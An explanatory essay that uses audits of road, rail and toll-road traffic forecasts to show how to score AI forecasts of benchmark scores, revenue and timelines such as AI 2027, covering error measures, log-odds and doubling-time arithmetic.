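# What audits of infrastructure demand forecasts teach about forecasting AI timelines

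## How forecasts are compared with outcomes

A demand forecast predicts how many vehicles or passengers will use a road or railway. Governments and investors rely on these forecasts to decide whether to build a project and how big to make it. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared the forecasts for finished projects with the actual traffic. Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar but much more recent record. Forecasters predicted what AI systems would be able to do, or how much money those systems would earn, by a certain date, and some of those dates have passed.

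*Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting* (Flyvbjerg 2005) reports that the passenger forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain, an elevated railway that opened in December 1999, was 2.5 times higher than actual traffic. The builders had sized everything for the forecast, so the platforms were too long for the shortened trains that ran, spare trains sat in the depot, and the operating company got into financial trouble. Forecasts that are too low also cost money. Flyvbjerg cites a British audit of roads that planners had made too small, and adding lanes to a full road costs far more than building them at the start.

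The size of the Skytrain error depends on which figures one uses and when one checks the forecast. Railway Gazette put ridership in July 2000 at 170,000 a day, against a forecast of 600,000 made five years earlier, so the forecast was 3.5 times the actual figure. A 2001 mailing-list post, *Ridership predictions, urban rail transit*, gives forecasts of 400,000 to 600,000 and actual ridership of 220,000, a ratio of 1.8 to 2.7. Ridership later grew. BK Magazine's *Sky Strain* (2009) described capacity as stretched to the limit at rush hour, and Taneerananon (2017) gives 720,000 passenger trips a day, which is above even the 600,000 forecast, though the network had grown from about 23 km to 31 km.

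Anyone who scores an AI forecast must also decide which published version to use and when to check the outcome. Transport researchers have had to settle on rules for these choices, and the rules are easier to understand if you know what goes into a demand forecast.

### How a demand forecast is made

The standard method dates from the 1950s, and McNally (2007), in *The Four Step Model*, describes its use as near universal. The forecaster divides the region into zones, anywhere from several hundred to several thousand of them, and estimates how many people and jobs each zone will have in the target year. (The textbook chapter *First Step of Four Step Modeling (Trip Generation)* lists this as preparation, but it is already a forecast in its own right.) Then come four steps:

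1. Trip generation: how many trips will start and end in each zone? The forecaster sorts households by income and car ownership and multiplies each group by a trip rate from a survey.
2. Trip distribution: where will people go? The model matches trips from homes to jobs, shops and so on, and favours destinations that are quick or cheap to reach.
3. Mode choice: what share will drive, and what share will take the bus or train?
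4. Route choice: which roads or lines will they use? Adding up the trips on one road or line gives the forecast for it.

McNally uses the example of an invented region with four zones and 4,000 households. A middle-income household in this region makes 7.0 trips a day if it has one car and 10.1 if it has two. Applying the full set of trip rates to the 1,400 households in the first zone gives about 11,500 trips a day. If all 320 of the zone's middle-income, one-car households bought a second car, the zone would produce nearly 1,000 more trips a day, or about 9 percent, so an error in predicting car ownership causes an error in the traffic forecast.

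The later steps multiply the number of trips from the first step by a series of shares. If 20 percent of those 11,500 trips go to the city centre and 30 percent of these go by rail, the line gets 690 trips a day from this zone. With shares of 25 and 40 percent, it gets 1,150. Neither pair of shares looks absurd, but the second gives a forecast two-thirds higher.

Collecting the data, fitting the model and producing forecasts can take years. McNally remarks that modellers apparently have little time left to study whether the models were right.

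### How an audit measures the error

An audit needs one forecast and one count for each project. Flyvbjerg takes the forecast that decision makers had in front of them when they approved the project, and the traffic in the first year of operation. The error is then:

percent difference from forecast = (actual − forecast) / forecast × 100

Zero is a perfect forecast, and a negative number means that the outcome fell short. If the Skytrain forecast was 2.5 times actual traffic, the result is −60 percent; with Railway Gazette's figures it is −72 percent. Positive values turn up on the same railway. On one day of the Songkran holiday in April 2026 its present, longer version carried 619,061 trips, which The Nation reported as nearly 24 percent above forecast, so +24. (That was a forecast for a single day, of course, and a much easier thing to get right than traffic on a line that does not exist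 yet.)

Project promoters object to both choices. They say that the forecast at approval is early and rough, and that later forecasts improve on it. Flyvbjerg replies that a forecast made after the decision cannot have informed it. His reply seems right for judging decisions but is less convincing for judging forecasting models, since the later forecast may better show what the model can do.

The second objection is that a new line needs a few years to build up its ridership. Flyvbjerg accepts that a fifth-year comparison would be better in principle, but very few projects have both a forecast and a count for the fifth year, so an audit limited to those projects would have almost no data.

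Data are scarce even under the looser rule. Flyvbjerg's group considered 485 projects but could use only 210. They dropped 151 because earlier evaluators had used adjusted traffic figures rather than real counts, and another 124 because the evaluators had measured the error in an incompatible way. Owners may also withhold figures that make a project look bad. Flyvbjerg therefore expects the typical forecast to be worse than the typical forecast in the sample.

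### Two ways to state the same error

Some researchers divide the error by actual traffic instead of the forecast, or report the ratio of forecast to actual traffic, as *Postconstruction Evaluation of Traffic Forecast Accuracy* does for Minnesota roads. These methods can give very different numbers for the same error. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005) reported in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* that actual traffic on 25 rail projects was on average 51.4 percent below forecast, and that forecasters had overestimated it by 105.6 percent. For every 100 passengers forecast, 48.6 came, and the shortfall of 51.4 is 51.4 percent of the forecast but about 106 percent of actual traffic.

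| Actual traffic per 100 forecast | Percent difference from forecast | Forecast's excess over actual |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −80% | +400% |
| 40 | −60% | +150% |
| 48.6 | −51.4% | +106% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | +100% | −50% |

The first measure cannot go below −100 percent, which would mean an empty railway, while the second has no upper limit. The website Planetizen reported the rail result under the headline *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%*, which a reader used to the first measure would take to mean that the trains were empty.

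An average overestimate also depends on whether the shortfalls are averaged before or after they are converted to overestimates. If two railways attract 80 and 20 percent of their forecast traffic, the average difference from forecast is −50 percent, which converts to an overestimate of 100 percent. But the individual overestimates are 25 and 400 percent, which average 212.5 percent. The 106 percent in the rail study was converted from the average shortfall, so it is lower than the average of the individual overestimates would be.

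### Bias and spread

Bias is the average error of a set of forecasts, and spread is how widely the individual errors scatter around that average. Suppose one office makes five forecasts, with percent differences of −55, −50, −50, −50 and −45. Its bias is −50 percent, and its spread is very small. Another office, with differences of −60, −30, 0, +30 and +60, has no bias but a lot of spread.

The second office has a smaller average error, ignoring sign, at 36 percent against the first office's 50. But the first office's forecasts are much easier to correct. Halving them all reduces the errors to −10, 0, 0, 0 and +10 percent. No single multiplier would improve the second office's forecasts by a comparable amount. Its clients need a realistic range around each forecast, so that they can plan for traffic 60 percent above or below what is expected.

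This is also why a correction from one field won't necessarily work in another. Halving the forecasts helps only if the next batch is biased in the same direction by about the same amount.

### Three kinds of AI forecast

Capability forecasts are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, often expressed as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. In this test, models fix real software bugs. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, according to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario.

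The traffic formula gives an error of −12 percent because it divides the shortfall by the whole predicted score. But the score rose by only 2.5 points, less than a fifth of the 13 points predicted in the scenario. For a new railway, the two measures are the same because passenger numbers start at zero. A benchmark usually has a starting score, so dividing by the whole score can make a poor forecast of progress look fairly accurate.

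Adoption forecasts cover how much people will use AI, what it will earn, or how far it will change work and output. Of the AI forecasts, these are the most like ridership forecasts, and the traffic formula applies to them unchanged. *AI 2027* forecast annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion, a percent difference of +11.

Forecasts of benchmark results and forecasts of adoption are worth scoring separately. The 2025 survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* asked for both. One respondent, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, counted five questions about benchmarks, four about risk categories, one about revenue and one about public attention to AI. This respondent's forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. A combined score would have let these opposite errors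 partly cancel, and with five benchmark questions and only one on revenue, it would have reflected adoption very little anyway.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody can score such a forecast properly until the event happens or the forecast date passes, but in the meantime one can check the growth rates it is based on.

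### From growth rates to dates

Many timelines rest on some quantity that doubles at regular intervals. The waiting time is then:

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold / current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. Suppose AI systems can complete software tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the threshold is 32-hour tasks. Reaching it requires five doublings, which would take 35 months at seven months each or 20 months at four months each.

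An error in the doubling time causes a proportional error in the predicted wait, so the error in months grows with the number of doublings left. With ten doublings left, doubling times of seven and four months give waits of 70 and 40 months. An error in the threshold has a smaller effect. If the right threshold was 64 hours rather than 32, the wait is one doubling longer, or four to seven months.

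An auditor can also compare levels instead of dates. A forecaster who assumes four-month doublings expects a 32-fold increase after 20 months. If the doublings actually take seven months, the increase by then is about 7-fold, 77 percent below forecast, and the 32-fold threshold is reached 15 months late. An auditor who reported only the 77 percent would make the forecast sound hopeless, even though the threshold would still be reached.

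*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) contains a real calculation of this type. The quantity is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, minus one (a factor of 1 means no help). Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a present factor of 2, a factor of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. A doubling time of about 3.5 months, which the AI Futures Project team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring the date forward to late 2027. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the team's full model, adds less than four months.

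Revised growth rates move published dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) shortened the doubling-time estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which will not hold if AI speeds up AI research. It also requires a known threshold, but according to the August update, it is unclear what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. Railway audits have nothing quite like this problem, because it is clear what counts as a passenger.

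### The pace ratio

The pace ratio, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the forecast speed, is a simpler summary for a forecast that describes a whole path, such as *AI 2027*. At a ratio of 1, events are on schedule, and at 0.5 they take twice as long as forecast. The corrected wait is the forecast wait divided by the ratio. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's quantitative predictions in February 2026, it put the ratio at roughly 0.65, so 12 months of the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. As in traffic studies, the same error can be stated as two different percentages, since progress that is 35 percent slower takes 54 percent longer.

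The scenario placed the period from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. Dividing the 21 months between publication and January 2027 by 0.65 gives 32 months, which moves the start of the period to late 2027. The same calculation moves its end from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

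A single ratio depends on several choices. The graders averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they did not want that topic to dominate. The individual predictions had a mean ratio of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. For the length of coding tasks, the graders found a ratio of 1.04 against a central path from their model, and 0.66 against the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. The rule that transport auditors use would require the published graph, because that is what readers had at the time.

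The ratio is also an imperfect measure of the forecasters' accuracy, because 2027 was the year they considered most likely and their median dates were later. Their medians could therefore have been about right even if the ratio is somewhat below 1.

The ratio also changes as new data come in. By August 2026 the same group put it at 0.7 to 0.9. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that the part of the acceleration due to AI itself was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This result covers one quantity at one company and is not a new average over all the predictions. But someone who had used the February ratio to delay every date in the scenario would have moved this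 one later when it should have been earlier.

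## How wrong traffic and ridership forecasts have been

Rail forecasts have usually been too high, often by a factor of two, while road forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others. The evidence comes from a fairly small number of audits of very different projects, which explains some of the disagreements between researchers.

### Rail and roads up to 1998

Flyvbjerg and colleagues published the first audit large enough for proper statistical tests. It covered 210 projects (27 rail, 183 road) that opened between 1969 and 1998 in 14 countries and together cost about $59 billion.

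Their average rail shortfall of 51.4 percent leaves out two German projects, which the researchers treated as statistical outliers. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 39.5 percent, so the two must have carried about twice their forecast traffic on average. It also raises the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, from 28 to 52 percentage points. Leaving them out probably gives a better picture of the typical rail project, but someone planning a railway may also want to know that 2 of the 27 projects did far better than forecast.

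Of the other 25, 84 percent had traffic more than 20 percent below forecast, 72 percent had traffic more than 40 percent below, and none had traffic more than 20 percent above. Ordinary uncertainty would have produced more forecasts that were too low, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspected promoters of inflating rail forecasts.

Road traffic averaged 9.5 percent above forecast, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20 percent, and a quarter by more than 40 percent. Forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high, so the average must be positive because the underestimates were larger. Traffic can exceed a forecast by any amount but can't fall more than 100 percent below it.

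### Toll roads

The 2005 audit could not separate toll roads from free ones. Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, had reason to study toll roads separately, since their lenders often get their money back only if enough drivers pay tolls. Between 2002 and 2005, Bain and colleagues built the agency a database of 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. Harvey (2019) reports in *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads* that first-year traffic averaged 77 percent of forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. By the fifth year, the average had risen only to 80 percent.

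The corresponding average for Australian toll roads is 45 percent below forecast. It comes from a study of 14 roads by Li and Hensher, but slides from BITRE (2019), the Australian government's transport research bureau, show that it covers only five of them. If one of those five had matched its forecast instead of falling 45 percent short, the average shortfall would have been nine points smaller.

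Forecasts for Norway's toll roads were much better on average. *Do Planners Get it Right?* (Welde and Odeck, 2011) compared 25 toll roads with 25 free roads. Traffic averaged 2.5 percent below forecast on the toll roads, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 19 percent above forecast on the free roads. The toll-road forecasts were not really more precise, because the standard deviations were almost the same, at 22 and 20.5 percentage points. Six of the 25 toll roads still opened with traffic more than 20 percent below forecast.

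Welde and Odeck report that Bain had found the same pattern internationally, in which forecast errors for toll roads and free roads had similar spreads but different averages.

### A larger and more routine sample of roads

The US National Academies published a much larger road audit in 2020 as NCHRP Report 934. It covers 1,291 projects in six US states and four European countries, and about 90 percent of the projects opened in 2003 or later. Traffic averaged 5.6 percent below forecast. The average size of the error, whether above or below forecast, was 17.3 percent, or about 3,500 vehicles a day. For 90 percent of the projects, traffic was between 38 percent below forecast and 37 percent above.

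These errors are smaller than those in the 2005 audit, but the work was also different. Almost half of the forecasts were for repaving. The road already exists in these cases, so the forecaster can start from a traffic count and only has to predict how it will change over a few years. Hoque (2022), in *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts*, a dissertation that uses the same road data, gives an average error of 14.5 percent for repaving and 20.2 percent for projects that added capacity. (New roads did best of all, at 10.6 percent, but there were only 28 of them.)

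Busy roads had smaller percentage errors. The average error was 24.6 percent for forecasts of up to 3,000 vehicles a day and 10.2 percent for forecasts above 60,000. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since an error of 500 vehicles is 25 percent of a forecast of 2,000 and less than 1 percent of a forecast of 60,000.

The direction of the bias depends on whether one averages over projects or road segments. A road project often has separate forecasts for several segments, such as the ramps and carriageways of an interchange. According to the National Academies, traffic averaged 5.6 percent below forecast across projects but 0.65 percent above forecast across the 3,911 segments. One agency seems to account for much of the difference. It supplied only 99 projects, but these contained 1,292 segments, a third of the total, and averaged 11.7 percent more traffic than forecast.

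### Have forecasts improved?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that forecasts did not improve over the 30 years they studied. The size of the rail errors was unrelated to the year a project was decided on or completed. Road errors grew towards the end of the period, mainly because of Denmark, where they rose from 3 to 55 percent in about a decade as forecasters mistook the slump during the oil crises for a lasting trend. Norway's forecasts did not improve either. Its toll-free roads had 18.6 percent more traffic than forecast if they opened in 2001–2004 and 19.4 percent more if they opened in 2005–2007.

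Most of the evidence that forecasts have improved comes from public transport in the United States. In 1990 Don Pickrell's *Urban rail transit projects* examined ten federally funded projects, including Washington's metro and small automated railways in Miami and Detroit. The government has repeated the study three times, and the Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) compares all four rounds. The last column of the table below adds up that report's counts of projects that fell more than 20 percent short of their ridership forecasts.

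| Audit | Projects | Average share of forecast reached | Median share | More than 20% below forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | 42% | 41% | 100% |
| 2003 | 19 | 67% | 64% | 68% |
| 2007 | 18 | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| 2020 | 27 | 92% | 90% | 37% |

Flyvbjerg's 25 rail projects scored 84 percent on the test in the last column. He and his colleagues had seen early results from the 2003 round and doubted that the improvement was statistically significant. Their caution seems fair for that date. The median did not move between 2003 and 2007 either, and the average rose partly because one project reached 217 percent of its forecast. The big change came with projects that opened between 2007 and 2015, well after Flyvbjerg's data end.

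Some of that change comes from the method. The 2020 round compared ridership with a forecast for the opening year. The earlier rounds had only forecasts for about 20 years ahead, so in 2003 and 2007 the auditors extrapolated ridership to the forecast year and compared one projection with another. The projects had changed too. All ten in the 1990 round were the first of their kind in their cities, whereas most of the later ones were in places that already had a rail line or busway.

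The 92 percent also depends on using a late forecast, the one in force when the government signed the grant. In Cleveland, for example, the planners of a bus line first forecast 21,100 trips a day and later reduced this to 13,500. The line carried 14,300, which is 6 percent above the late forecast and 32 percent below the early one. Across the 17 projects for which the agency lists both forecasts, ridership averaged 87 percent of the late forecast and 80 percent of the early one, so revisions before the grant removed part of the error.

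GAO's *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that ridership forecasts improved, but "not consistently over time". By GAO's count, the share of projects with ridership within 20 percent of forecast was 0, 32, 11 and then 48 percent over four rounds. The transit agency's own figure for the third round is 33 percent, and GAO doesn't explain the difference. Of the eight later projects GAO examined, only two had completed their evaluations, and both had ridership about 30 percent below forecast. The pandemic will make the other six forecasts hard to evaluate.

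Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?*, studied a wider sample of 164 large US transit projects, including many outside the federal grant programme, and found a worse average, with ridership 24.6 percent below forecast. The average shortfall was about 52 percent for forecasts made before 2000 and about 22 percent for those made since then. Hoque's dissertation, which draws on the same database, shows a smaller improvement, from 42 to about 21 percent. An unexpected fall in US transit ridership after 2012 offset some of the improvement.

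The improvement is mostly a reduction in bias, and the errors are still almost as large. In the dissertation, ridership averaged 44 percent below forecast on projects counted before 2000 and 19 percent below on those counted after 2015. But the average size of the error, in either direction, fell only from 48 to 42 percent, because the spread grew. The middle 90 percent of outcomes ran from −81 to +2 percent in the older group and from −85 to +61 percent in the newer one. The groups are small, with 20 and 37 projects.

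In Hoque's data, the average error in road traffic forecasts, ignoring sign, fell from about 31 percent for projects that opened before 2003 to about 16 percent for those that opened later. The National Academies researchers suggest that better data and models may have helped, but also that forecasting may have become easier because states now build fewer big projects. The records exaggerate this shift, because those that survive from earlier decades are mostly for major projects, while the recent ones include a lot of resurfacing. The change in project mix probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the difference in error between repaving and adding capacity is only about six points and the average error fell by about fifteen.

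The two sides mostly describe different projects. Flyvbjerg's sample stops in 1998, and only about a tenth of the roads in the newer sample opened before 2003. Those older roads had on average about 15 percent more traffic than forecast, close to the 9.5 percent in Flyvbjerg's sample. Average traffic fell below forecast only for later roads, partly because of the 2008 recession.

### Errors at longer horizons

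The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the count used to check it. Hoque's road data show how the error grows with it:

| Years from forecast to count | Projects | Average error, ignoring sign | Bias | Middle 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 12.4% | −7.0% | −30% to +12% |
| 1 | 228 | 14.4% | −6.0% | −35% to +26% |
| 2 | 345 | 15.4% | −7.3% | −40% to +21% |
| 3 | 264 | 17.5% | −7.8% | −36% to +30% |
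| 4 | 139 | 16.0% | −9.9% | −35% to +21% |
| 5 or more | 262 | 23.7% | +1.7% | −42% to +59% |

Even forecasts for the same year missed by 12 percent on average, though traffic counts also have errors. The average error then grows gradually until the last row, where nearly all the extra error comes from traffic above the forecast. (Hoque's text describes traffic in this group as lower than forecast on average, but the figure in his table is positive.) The National Academies researchers found the same asymmetry with a statistical model that allowed for other differences between projects. Each extra year of horizon added about 1 percent to the median traffic, while the low end of the range barely changed or rose less.

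An older study of roads around Minneapolis and St Paul fits this pattern. *Post-Construction Evaluation of Traffic Forecast Accuracy* (2009), from Minnesota's transport department, covers 108 project reports and finds that the further ahead a forecast was made, the more traffic exceeded it.

Transit errors also grow with the horizon, but in the opposite direction. In Hoque's data, ridership averaged 36 percent below forecast on the 67 projects with horizons of more than five years, and about 15 percent below on the 36 projects with shorter horizons. A long horizon alone is therefore a reason to widen the range around a forecast, but not to move it up or down.

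Longer-range forecasts also tend to be for bigger projects, which are harder to forecast anyway, so we can't tell from the raw tables how much of the error comes from time alone. One way to avoid the problem is to ask for a shorter forecast. Since 2013 the Federal Transit Administration has required applicants to estimate how many people would use the project if it existed today, and a forecast for 10 or 20 years ahead is optional.

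### What the samples leave out

None of these audits uses a random sample. Researchers used projects that had both a forecast and a count on record, and agencies often throw the forecasts away. The National Academies team collected records on 2,611 road projects but could use only 1,291, because many had not opened yet and others lacked counts or failed quality checks. For 38 percent of the projects it used, the team had no definite opening date and estimated one from the type of work.

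One agency, anonymized in the report as Agency E, supplied 562 of the 1,291 projects, or 44 percent. It had recorded nearly every forecast since the early 2000s, so its data are the most complete in the sample, but they also heavily influence the result. Its projects averaged 9.5 percent below forecast, compared with 2.7 percent for all the others. But its forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of 13.7 percent compared with 20.1 percent, perhaps because so many of the projects were routine.

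Agency E also did not record the forecasting method for its projects. This weakens one of the study's more useful comparisons, in which regional travel models had an average error of 16.9 percent and simple extrapolations of past counts had 22.2 percent. The comparison includes only agencies that recorded their method, and they may have used models on different kinds of roads.

Bain and Polakovic, who wrote the 2005 report for Standard & Poor's, suspected, as Flyvbjerg did, that the missing projects are the worse ones. If they are right, the true average for toll roads was lower than 77 percent. Welde and Odeck covered 25 of the 33 toll projects started in Norway between 1990 and 2007, an unusually high share, but even they often lacked data for the projects whose traffic was hardest to predict. Every audit also covers only projects that somebody decided to build, which can create another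 bias.

### The kind of project matters most

Transport forecasts have no general tendency to be too high. The bias depends on the kind of project, and to some extent on the country and period:

| Kind of project | Projects | Average difference from forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US urban heavy rail | 15 | −48.5% | Hoque |
| US commuter rail | 22 | −34.2% | Hoque |
| Toll roads worldwide | 104 | −23% | Harvey |
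| US light rail | 43 | −20.6% | Hoque |
| Repaving of roads | 618 | −9.2% | Hoque |
| US bus rapid transit | 32 | −7.6% | Hoque |
| Norwegian toll roads | 25 | −2.5% | Welde and Odeck |
| Adding capacity to roads | 281 | +1.3% | Hoque |
| Roads in 14 countries, up to 1998 | 183 | +9.5% | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
| Norwegian free roads | 25 | +19.0% | Welde and Odeck |

In Flyvbjerg's audit, ridership on 25 railways fell short of forecasts by an average of 51.4 percent, while roads had an average of 109.5 vehicles for every 100 forecast. If a planner cut every forecast by the average rail shortfall, a road forecast of 100 vehicles would become 48.6, less than half the average actual traffic.

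## How wrong AI forecasts have been

Over the past two years, AI forecasters have mostly forecast too low. Their benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate for 2025 but much too low for 2026, their revenue forecasts were about half of companies' actual revenue, and researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. Exceptions include several bold predictions by company leaders that failed. As with roads and railways, the direction of the error depends on the kind of forecast, but the AI record is much smaller and hardly any of it covers more than three years.

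### The survey for 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the coming year, and 421 responded (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most of these volunteers heard about the survey through X or the site's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Percent difference from forecast |
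|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −8% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +32% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +21% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +2% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +90% |
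| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −69% |

The average error on the five benchmarks, ignoring sign, was 13 percent, close to the 14.4 percent that Hoque found for road forecasts one year ahead. On all five, the respondents did better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by 13 percent on SWE-bench Verified and by 70 percent on FrontierMath. They did worse than a forecast of no change only on public concern about technology, which barely moved.

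The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2 to about 25 percent. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high after it. These errors partly cancelled when the forecasts were combined.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 87 percent of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70 percent for Cybench and 58 percent for revenue. Averaged over the seven questions the figure is 77 percent, so as a group they judged their own uncertainty quite well, except about revenue. (Later sections take up why revenue ran ahead. The starting figure in the survey was also several months old.)

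Four more questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. Some road forecasts can't be checked either, because agencies have lost the traffic counts.

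### Scores with a ceiling

Percent difference works badly for scores that can't exceed 100 percent. Going from 50 to 60 percent and going from 89 to 99 percent are both gains of ten points, but the second removes ten of every eleven remaining failures. A better measure is the log-odds of the score:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction, so p / (1 − p) is the number of problems solved for each one unsolved. The error is the log-odds of the outcome minus the log-odds of the forecast. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent is 0.4, and a rise from 89 to 99 percent is 2.5.

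Benjamin Todd (2026) gives a good example from his own record in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. It was 94 percent by September. The percent difference is +194, but even a perfect score would have given only +213, so this measure could not have shown a much larger error. In log-odds, the forecast is −0.75 (about one solved problem for every two unsolved) and the outcome is +2.75 (nearly 16 solved for every one unsolved), an error of 3.5.

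| Forecast | Percent difference | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | −8% | −0.55 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | +2% | +0.03 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | +21% | +0.57 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | +32% | +1.03 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | +194% | +3.51 |

The errors on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are the same size, although one percentage is more than twice the other. The forecast for Cybench is still the worst of the survey's benchmark forecasts, and Todd's error is more than three times as large as the Cybench error.

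The same log-odds scale can convert an error in a score into an error in time. Todd also forecast 97 percent for 2030. A straight line in log-odds from 32 percent at the end of 2026 to 97 percent at the end of 2030 passes the real score of 94 percent in about April 2030, so that score came roughly three and a half years early. Todd says more than three years. He adds that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. This is nearly true in log-odds as well, where the steps are 0.71 and 0.81.

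Log-odds also have a weakness, because they assume a ceiling of exactly 100 percent. Epoch AI thinks 5 to 10 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems are probably faulty. If a tenth of the problems were unsolvable, the ceiling would be 90 percent, and the survey's error on that benchmark would grow from −0.55 to −1.6. Revenue and task lengths have no ceiling, so the ordinary percent difference works for them.

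### The 2022 tournament and the newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two larger exercises. The older one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to four AI results that later happened:

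| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasts predate ChatGPT's release, so they are now mostly of historical interest. They do help show whether such forecasters are simply sceptical about technology, because the same groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, which was 97 percent below the superforecasters' median forecast of 0.32 million and 98 percent below the experts' median of 0.60 million.

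Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the settled questions, including those on energy and weapons. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule was hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the newer exercise, LEAP, in which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since 2025. In one round, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After that round closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent, about five years earlier than the median expert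 had expected, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53 percent, for the end of 2025.

However, the benchmark is rather unreliable. A reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's post that the relevant set had 15 problems, so 33 percent means five solved problems, and each extra one adds nearly seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the leading models had each solved one problem, though together they had solved three different ones.

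Another LEAP question used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and close to the other two.

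The experts' longer forecasts look even more cautious. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, an 8-hour horizon would follow in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert expected it in 2030, which implies that doublings would slow to about one every two and a half years. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert expected that slowdown. Superforecasters expected the 8-hour horizon in 2028, and the public in 2037.

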